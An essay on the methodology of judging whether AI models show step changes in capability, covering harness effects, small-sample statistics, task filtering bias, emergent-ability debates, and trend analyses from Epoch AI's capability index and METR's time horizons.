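Users can treat the model and its harness as one system, because someone who needs working code has no reason to care which part improved, as long as the price is acceptable. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed how a harness managed a model's limited context window, without changing the model, and the number of software tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Lewis concludes that evaluations should test the model and harness together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) accepts that the score belongs to the combination but objects to publishing it under the model's name. On one software benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a larger difference than many papers report between models.

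The counterargument is that a harness gain is weak evidence about the new model, because the old one might have gained as much from the same harness. The gain may also depend on help that users do not have. GenCorrect gets feedback from an official judge 50 times per task on which subtasks remain unsolved. A programmer with a new problem usually has no such judge and has to pick one program from the hundreds generated. A gain in pass@1 is more useful to them because it requires neither a judge nor a way to choose among programs.

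Separating the model's contribution from the harness's may remain important as models improve. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on questions for general-purpose assistants. Changing the harness shifted the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, by up to 28 points on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

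The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time. People designed o1-ioi's procedure for generating tests and filtering programs, whereas o3 learned in training to check its programs against brute-force solutions. Nvidia's training data included examples of a model improving an earlier solution, which prepared its model for GenCorrect. A new model may do work that the harness did for the previous one, and running both in the old harness can understate the improvement because the new model no longer needs that help. The two models should therefore be compared in both harnesses at the same budget. If the new model leads in both, the claim that it is better is sound, but if it leads only in its own harness, the developer has shown only that the system as a whole is better.

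## Can chance or the choice of tasks produce an apparent jump?

Two models can get misleading scores even when they run in the same harness with the same budget. The new model may have had a lucky run, or the evaluator may have picked tasks on which the old model had been unlucky. Steady progress can also look sudden if the tasks are all about equally difficult.

### Small samples

Suppose a model attempts 50 hard tasks and solves none. Its true success rate could still be above zero, because a model that solves 6% of such tasks has a 4.5% chance of failing all 50. By the usual 95% standard, a score of zero out of 50 rules out only rates above about 6%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of tasks. For the 30 or so hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in Nvidia's table, on which o4-mini scored zero, the limit is about 10%.

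If the next model solves 5 of the 50, its score is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. To judge whether the improvement is real, researchers calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. By convention, they look for a p-value below 0.05.

The p-value here is about 0.06, whether or not the models attempted the same tasks. If they attempted separate sets of 50 tasks, five of the 100 results are successes. If the models were equally good, the chance that all five successes would belong to one model is 2 × C(50, 5) / C(100, 5), or 0.056. If they attempted the same 50 tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ count. There are five, and the new model solved them all. Equally good models would each have a 1/2 chance of being the one to solve any of these tasks, so the chance that either model solves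 all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063.

A real improvement can still give a p-value of 0.06. Suppose the old model can solve none of these tasks and the new one solves 10% of them. With 50 shared tasks, the new model has only a 38% chance of getting the six successes needed to bring p below 0.05. With 100 tasks, the chance is 94%.

On LiveCodeBench Pro, the same test gives much stronger evidence of a gain on medium problems than on hard ones, although the gain on hard problems is more striking. GPT-5.2 apparently solved four hard problems and o4-mini solved none, so p is 0.125. GPT-5.2 solved 31 more medium problems than o4-mini, and p would be about 0.002 even if the two models' successes overlapped as little as their totals allow.

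### Pairing, repeated runs and clusters

Giving both models the same tasks helps more when the old model can solve some of them. Suppose the old model solves 50 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 58. If the new model solved those 50 plus eight more, p is 0.008. If it solved 28 tasks that the old model failed but failed 20 that the old model solved, p is about 0.3. Both cases have the same totals, so readers can tell them apart only if the evaluator publishes the result for every task.

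Small differences on a leaderboard often fail such a test. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, cites a study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Among the top thirty submissions, paired tests could not distinguish any submission from the one ranked just below it.

Repeated runs reduce another source of chance, since a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the benefit of repetition for tasks whose success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With K attempts per task, the variance of the average score is (1 + 2/K)/3 times its value with one attempt. Four attempts halve the variance, but no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds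 of it, because the rest comes from which tasks are in the set.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models attempt the same tasks on real benchmarks, variation between attempts usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of tasks does. Its example is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. For two models that solve about half of them, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator makes one attempt per task and doesn't pair the models' results by task. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

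Eight attempts at each of 50 tasks give 400 results, but an evaluator who treats these as 400 independent tasks will make the score look far more precise than it is. Tasks from the same contest may also be related, because the same people set them and may favour similar ideas. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a group of tasks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

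Suppose 50 contest problems come from five contests of ten problems each, and results within a contest have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent problems, so the 50 problems provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%, compared with 6% if all 50 were independent.

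*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is 50% too small, a gain that appears to be two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for significance, is actually one.

Some claims don't need all of these corrections. Wang notes that the choice of tasks is not a source of error if people care only about a specific set of tasks, such as famous open problems. Similarly, OpenAI's system solved all five problems at the 2026 AtCoder final, and reporting that result requires no confidence interval. But five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55% on similar problems. For the 12 out of 12 solved at the 2025 ICPC finals, the lower limit is 78%.

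### Tasks that the old model failed

People looking for a step change often start with a list of tasks that the old model failed. Suppose the old model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, so it fails about 70 in one run. If the evaluator reruns the same model on those 70, it will solve about 21. Its score rises from 0% to 30%, although the model has not changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because the list contains tasks on which the model was unlucky, and its luck is unlikely to be as bad the second time.

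The effect is smaller when some tasks are nearly impossible for the model and others are easy. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports the share of o3's 1,162 attempts at each of 102 Codeforces problems that were correct, so the effect can be calculated for real contest problems. With one attempt per problem, o3 would fail about 56. A second attempt at those 56 would solve about six, so o3 would appear to improve from 0% to 11% on those problems.

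Requiring several failures before a task goes on the list may reduce the effect. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a model that has failed a task n times in a row will solve it on the next attempt with probability 1/(n + 2), which is 33% after one failure, 17% after four and 10% after eight. But if every task has the same 30% success rate, the model will still solve 30% on the next run, however many failures were required.

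The simplest remedy is to run the old model again alongside the new one. If the old model solves 30% of the tasks it previously failed and the new one solves 45%, the gain is 15 points, not 45. An evaluator who has many attempts from the old model can use half of them to choose the tasks and the other half to calculate the old model's score.

The evaluator should also keep the tasks that the old model passed, since the new model may fail some of them. In the example with 28 gains and 20 losses, the old model scored 50% on the full set and the new model scored 58%. If the evaluator had kept only the 50 tasks that the old model failed, the scores would have been 0% and 56%.

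### Filtering against one model

Rerunning the old model corrects for bad luck but not for lasting differences between models. Suppose models A and B each reliably solve 60 of 100 tasks, including 40 that both solve. If the evaluator keeps only the 40 tasks that A fails, B solves 20 of them. A scores 0% and B scores 50%, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. Keeping only the tasks that B fails would reverse the scores.

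In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this with 18 language models and four sets of questions on logical inference and common sense. They used each model to remove the questions that were easy for it, then tested all the models on the remaining questions. Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered all the models' scores, but their ranking depended on which model was the filter. A model scored especially low if it shared a base model with the filter.

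On one of the question sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the harshest filter. A few questions could then change a model's rank. The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. The programming equivalent is a task whose tests reject correct programs. An evaluator who collects tasks that a model fails will also collect these, and no later model can pass them until someone fixes the tests.

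Some newer benchmarks use a panel of models and drop the tasks that too many of them solve. Li shows that this still puts each panel member at a disadvantage. Suppose a benchmark keeps a task only if fewer than half of four models solve it, and one of the three models other than A has solved it. The benchmark then drops the task if A solves it and keeps it if A fails. A's own result can therefore remove only tasks that A solved. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, the disadvantage persisted when panel members answered in a different prompt format. When half of the panel came from one line of models, other models in that line were also at a small disadvantage.

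The model used to filter the tasks may no longer be available to rerun. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, excludes many candidate questions because a version of GPT-3 answered them correctly. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that GPT-3 models do significantly better on the part of the benchmark that did not go through this filter. The version used for filtering is no longer available. An evaluator who expects to compare models later should therefore collect extra attempts from the current model while it can still be run, on tasks it passes as well as tasks it fails.

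Leaving out the tasks that one company's old model could solve can make a claimed step change look larger or smaller than it is. A rival's new model will have an unfair advantage over the old model on the remaining tasks. The company's own next model may share some of the old model's weaknesses, so the same tasks could understate its improvement relative to the rival's.

### How steady progress can look like a step

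Even a well-chosen set of tasks can make steady progress look sudden. The rating formula that Zheng and colleagues used, 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400)), gives the chance that a contestant rated R solves a problem rated D. OpenAI rated o1-ioi, with its full selection procedure, at 2214 and the early o3 at 2724. At those ratings, the chances of solving problems of different difficulty are:

| Problem rating | Model rated 2214 | Model rated 2724 | Gain in percentage points |
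|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 98.4% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 2000 | 77% | 98% | 21 |
| 2500 | 16% | 78% | 62 |
| 3000 | 1% | 17% | 16 |
| 3500 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 |

A benchmark of problems rated 2500 would show a large jump, and one of problems rated 1500 would show almost no change. With equal numbers of problems at all five levels, the score would rise from 39% to 59%. An evaluator can therefore make the same 510-point improvement look large or small by choosing the difficulty of the problems.

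How sudden a gain looks also depends on how many models were released between the two. If the 510 points had come in ten equal steps, no step would have raised the score on problems rated 2500 by more than about 7 percentage points. A developer that released only the first and last of these models would appear to have made a sudden leap. Judging whether 510 points is a lot for the time it took requires the earlier trend in ratings, because the percentages don't show how fast ratings had been rising.

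The formula also shows which problems give the most information about a model. Zheng and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a rating from how quickly the fit gets worse as the rating moves away from its best value. Ignoring their prior guess, 30 problems that a model solves half the time give its rating a standard error of about 63 points. If the model solves them only 1% of the time, the standard error is about 320 points. Problems that a model can barely solve are therefore a poor way to measure how much it has improved, even though they attract the most attention.

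### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers disagree about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so extrapolating from the small models would not predict it.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that all-or-nothing scoring creates apparent jumps in capability. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% and then 59%, so steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability.

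*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested whether the choice of metric can produce an apparent jump, using four GPT-3 models of different sizes that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size when only a completely correct answer counted, but smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong characters. Adding more test questions also showed that the small models were sometimes right, although a smaller test could have given them a score of zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

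Contest problems have both of these features, because one mistake can make a whole program fail and a few attempts can hide a low success rate. On ten of the 102 problems in OpenAI's table, o3 succeeded at least once but in fewer than 1% of its attempts. With one attempt per problem, it would have a 96% chance of failing all ten. A later model that succeeded in 50% of attempts would solve about five of them, and would seem to have five abilities that o3 lacked entirely.

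Some jumps remain under a different metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four exam and mathematics tests, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For two of these tests, both multiple-choice exams, the improvement began at the same threshold even when measured with a continuous metric, the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

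*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute also depends on what counts as mastering a task. This matters in programming because a sorting program with one comparison reversed has nearly all the right characters but is useless to someone who needs a sorted list. Pass-or-fail scoring can exaggerate how suddenly a model improved and still be the best measure of whether the model can do the job.

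More recent experiments support parts of both positions. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points at each size. The models had to add numbers with more digits than any in their training data. At many sizes, they fell into two groups, one that largely succeeded and one that largely failed, even on a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, so a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump where the chance of success had risen smoothly. Models below a minimum size never learned the skill, so there was also a real threshold.

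In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked how ten versions of each of five small models performed during training on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different time in each version and earlier on average in larger models. Each jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which control how much each earlier word influences the next prediction. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the model saved just before the jump, it recovered most of the later performance. The jump therefore reflected a change inside the model and not just the scoring.

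*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. The experiments that found real jumps mostly used small models and simple tasks, so they are weak evidence about contest programming. Training many copies of a frontier model would cost too much, so although the released model has the new ability, an evaluator usually can't tell whether it came from a better design or a lucky training run.

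An evaluator can publish a more gradual measure alongside the number of tasks solved, which for contest problems could be the success rate over many attempts, the points earned including subtasks, or a rating. If the number of tasks solved jumps while the gradual measure keeps rising steadily, all-or-nothing scoring probably created the jump. If both jump, that explanation is unlikely.

### Selective reporting and advance registration

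Chance is more likely to produce an apparent jump when people publish only their successes. Suppose 200 people each retry a task that the old model failed, and the old model solves such tasks 2% of the time. About four will succeed even if they are still using the old model. If only those four post their results, readers will see four first successes and none of the 196 failures.

Developers can mislead readers in the same way by choosing which benchmarks to report. If a new model is no better than the old one on any of 20 independent benchmarks, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant gain at the 0.05 level. Readers can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of benchmarks, which gives 0.0025 here, but only if they know how many the developer ran.

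Registering the evaluation in advance makes this kind of selection visible. Before running the new model, the evaluator publishes the tasks or a rule for choosing them, along with the harness, the number of attempts, the old model used as the baseline, and the smallest gain that will count as a step change. If the tasks must stay secret, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that anyone can later use to confirm that the tasks did not change.

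Li's paper gives an example from another field, the prediction of missing links in a database of word meanings. Li fixed the design and decision rules before training any models on the full database, then compared 15 pairs of models. One pair changed places when the test included entries that the standard benchmark leaves out, and the other 14 did not. Li also reports that the confidence intervals are not corrected for testing 15 pairs and that the reversal disappeared in one of the sensitivity checks. If the paper had described only the pair that changed places, the result would have seemed much stronger.

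Evaluators can also test the procedure before they use it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method by Kaplan (2026) that includes a null test, in which researchers compare two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any significant difference is a false alarm. For a claimed step change, evaluators could run the old model twice, select tasks from the first run in the usual way, and treat the second run as a new model's. The procedure is faulty if it finds a step change between the two runs.

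OpenAI followed some of these principles in its Codeforces evaluation. It used all but one of the suitable rounds it had access to, so it had little room to pick favourable problems. However, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* explains that OpenAI built this test only after a set of mostly easier problems had shown very strong performance. That did not raise o3's score on the harder problems, but OpenAI might never have given a weaker model the same test, and the public would not have seen its result.

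Contests fix the tasks, time limits and scoring in advance, but they do not necessarily require companies to announce their entries. No AI result from the 2026 ICPC World Finals appears to be public, which could mean that no company entered a system or that a company entered one, did badly and did not publish the result. If companies announced their entries before each contest, the public record would include their failures as well as their wins.

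## When does a gain break the earlier trend?

A new model can be better than the previous one even if the rate of improvement has not increased. To call the gain a step change, an evaluator has to compare it with the earlier trend, using a measure that also covers the earlier models. A single benchmark seldom stays useful long enough to show that trend, because scores are near zero while the tasks are too hard, rise for a while, and flatten near 100% once the tasks are too easy.

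Suppose five successive models each gain two units of ability, and evaluators run them all on an easy benchmark and a hard one.

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| B | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| C | 4 | 88% | 12% |
| D | 6 | 98% | 50% |
| E | 8 | 99.8% | 88% |

Every model improved by the same amount, but progress seems to stop after model C on the easy benchmark and to start there on the hard one.

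### Putting benchmarks on one scale

An item response model estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each task together. The usual version is

chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The contest rating formula has the same shape but uses the same a for every problem.

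The table above uses a = 1 and difficulties of 2 and 6. An evaluator who didn't know the difficulties could still calculate the distance between the benchmarks from model C's scores alone. With a = 1, the formula gives θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. C's 88% puts it two units above the easy benchmark, and its 12% puts it two units below the hard one, so the benchmarks are four units apart. If A had taken only the easy benchmark and E only the hard one, the evaluator could still calculate that E is eight units ahead of A, because A is two units below the easy benchmark, the hard benchmark is four units above the easy one, and E is two units above the hard one.

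The research organisation Epoch AI uses this idea in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats each benchmark as one task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

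The method assumes one number can describe a model's ability. If a developer trains a model mainly to write contest programs, its index will rise only a little, understating its improvement at contests. Ho and colleagues also warn that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that estimates vary with how evaluators run the models.

In November 2026 Epoch changed the ECI to a Bayesian model. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows the range as it takes in results. ECI scores published before the change may therefore differ from the current ones.

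### Eight curves and four measures

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon (how long a task takes humans), an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine learning programs. The mathematics index applies the item response formula to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

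Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. A third was a line that could change slope once if the data supported it. The other five steepened gradually, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

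A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict poorly, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later models' results. It then added the later results one at a time, refitting and testing the curves each time. Epoch had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

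The two unconnected lines did best overall on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, but several steepening curves did nearly as well. The study is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up abruptly. The researchers also knew that reasoning models had performed well when they gave those models a separate line. This gave the two lines an advantage that testing on later data does not remove.

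The label "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and their models used more computing power on each answer. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from the extra computing power, and a comparison with equal computing power per answer might show a smaller break.

#### WeirdML V2

A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

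*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML results into human working time and finds a doubling about every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The time more than tripled from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 6.2 hours for o1-preview three months later. It then grew sixfold over the next 17 months, doubling every six or seven months. This looks more like a jump in level than a faster rate of progress, although the estimates for single models are rough.

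### o1-mini, o1 and Claude Fable 5

Epoch AI updated the ECI analysis with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. Epoch also published a 90% prediction interval around each line, the range that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. The table compares three models with both lines. The 143.7 for Claude Fable 5 comes from extending the non-reasoning line past February 2025, where Epoch ended it.

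| Model | Release | ECI | Non-reasoning line | Reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 (127.3–137.7) | 137.3 (133.3–140.6) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 (129.0–139.2) | 141.0 (137.6–144.2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 162.0 (158.9–166.9) |

o1-mini scored four points above the old line but inside its range, so by this standard it didn't break the trend. o1 was outside the range three months later. Even the bottom of the 90% confidence interval for o1's own score, 140.9, was above the 139.2 that the old trend allowed.

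Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026 but was only half a point above the reasoning line. A rising trend is expected to produce new records, and this one came roughly when the trend predicted. The model was also 19 points above the extended non-reasoning line. About 5 of those points come from the gap between the two lines when o1-mini came out, and nearly all the rest come from the reasoning line's steeper slope since then. Fable 5 is therefore part of a step change if the comparison starts in early 2024, but not if it starts in 2025.

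Epoch fitted both lines afterwards, so neither was a real forecast. Of the ten models behind the non-reasoning line, five came out after o1-mini. A straight line through only the first five reaches about 129 at o1-mini's release, so o1-mini's score of 136.6 would have been more than seven points above the trend. That line would have been a poor guide because it used so few models and their scores had large errors. Still, o1-mini might well have looked more surprising in September 2024 than it does in Epoch's table.

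The result for Fable 5 doesn't depend on hindsight in the same way. A line through the 12 earlier record-setting reasoning models predicts a score of 161.8 for its release date, and a line that also includes Fable 5 predicts almost the same score. No model in the data from the next two months beat Fable 5, and by 1 September the record was nearly three points below the line, which was still within the normal scatter.

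### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and generally uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

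This resembles an item response model in which human working time sets the difficulty:

chance of success = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs and h is the model's horizon. The horizon refers to human working time, not the model's, which is usually much shorter. A model's chance of success can also differ from 50% on individual tasks of that length. For example, GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third on every run, another third on none, and the rest on some runs.

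The best models' time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the pace may have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and again found a seven-month doubling time for the whole period, though it had to reuse the old estimates for models from before 2023.

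*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times under a seven-month doubling. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. As a rough check, the best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, so reaching 27 hours took nearly five doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.3 months. The one-hour and 27-hour estimates come from different tasks, so they can't confirm the 3.6-month figure exactly, but they are hard to reconcile with a seven-month doubling.

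#### How precise are the horizons?

Kinniment and colleagues note in the full title of their update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR's older tasks had become too easy for the best models. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of them took human contractors eight hours or less, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed the human time instead of measuring it.

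Such uncertainty can change the apparent rate of progress. In METR data reproduced in an earlier Epoch AI analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 162 minutes on 19 November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes five days later. The doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 5.8 months if measured to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 3.8 months if measured to Claude Opus 4.5. METR therefore fits a line to many models.

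Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could have happened if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

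The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore added much less difficulty than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

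Fithian's result casts doubt on some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. In the data that Epoch reproduces, the horizon rose from 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 30 minutes for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Almost all of this rise was in the range where a longer horizon required little extra ability. This can't explain the growth since early 2025, which was from about an hour upwards.

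### The dispute over the acceleration

#### Did reinforcement learning give only a temporary boost?

Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of the cost of training. If it is 1% of the budget, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. If it is half the budget, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Gains from reinforcement learning may therefore slow as it becomes most of the budget.

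The faster trend held on the ECI from September 2024 to June 2026, and METR's update found rapid growth as late as November. Growth could still slow in 2027, but a rise can be a step change even if the pace doesn't last. The objection is therefore stronger against forecasts that extend the trend than against the claim that a step change occurred.

#### Does a point always mean the same amount?

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody can show that a rise from 130 to 131 on the ECI is as large an improvement as one from 160 to 161. If so, phrases such as "twice as fast" and "a big leap" have no fixed meaning. Fithian's finding about METR's scale is an example of this problem.

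The ECI also changes as Epoch adds benchmarks and results. In the version behind Epoch's earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1, although both models had already been released when Epoch made the first estimate. The differences are within the margin of error, but an evaluator should still compare old and new models using scores from the same version.

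Lewis's argument most weakens claims of gradual acceleration, because smoothly stretching the scale can turn a straight line into a steepening curve. Such stretching cannot turn smooth progress into a sudden jump or a sharp corner. The jump at the first reasoning models is therefore better supported than any particular growth rate, provided the scale has no irregularity at that level. The mathematics index, built from different tests, also shows a break, which is reassuring. However, telling a corner from a gentle bend takes many data points, and Epoch had only 23 record-setting models in September.

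#### When did the break happen?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch dated the break in the ECI to 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it also ends before their release. The ECI break therefore seems to have come too early for reasoning models to have caused it. The same analysis dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, after those models came out.

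The method probably explains most of this. Epoch fitted two lines that had to meet at the break, which allows a change of slope but no jump. If ability jumped in September 2024, the steeper line has to start before then to make up the height. The two separate lines from Epoch's later analysis are 4.7 points apart at o1-mini's release and, if extended backwards, cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September should therefore produce an earlier break when the lines are joined.

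The earlier analysis supports some kind of acceleration. The bent line scored better than a single straight line in 90% of random resamples of the data, on a standard measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The ECI rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 afterwards. But Epoch did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth until its April 2026 study.

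The 17-month interval for the date also shows how long it can take to locate a break. In simulations with a single clean break, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months. Real changes may be gradual, and several may overlap.

#### Anthropic's models in 2026

A similar dispute concerns more recent models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at the company. On METR's graph of a capability index for Anthropic's models, the newest trend line rises by 29 points a year. METR argued that a one-off jump could not explain the data.

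In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph, grouping the models differently and drawing different lines. dprkay thinks the graph fits a large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This version still contains an acceleration, but a smaller one, because the jump accounts for part of the rise. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the versions, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

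### How far do the indices apply to algorithmic programming?

Epoch found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer automatically. Contest problems can also be checked this way, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, so progress on them probably sped up too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models still did poorly when a task required judgment, which is consistent with Epoch's finding. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

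Contest ratings are consistent with this pattern over a short period. OpenAI's estimated Codeforces ratings rose by a little over 400 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, and again from o1-preview to o1. The same models scored 128.8, 135.8 and 142.7 on the ECI, a gain of about 7 points each time, so the two measures rose together between May and December 2024. But nobody appears to have rated a series of models from before GPT-4o in the same way, so we can't tell from the ratings how fast contest ability had been rising earlier.

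The match also fails when the number of attempts changes. The released version of o3 scored 147.1 on the ECI, 4.4 points above o1. At the earlier conversion rate, this would give o3 a contest rating of about 1950, nearly 800 points below the rating OpenAI's early o3 achieved with more than a thousand attempts per problem. An evaluator can't determine from a general index how much of such a difference comes from the model.

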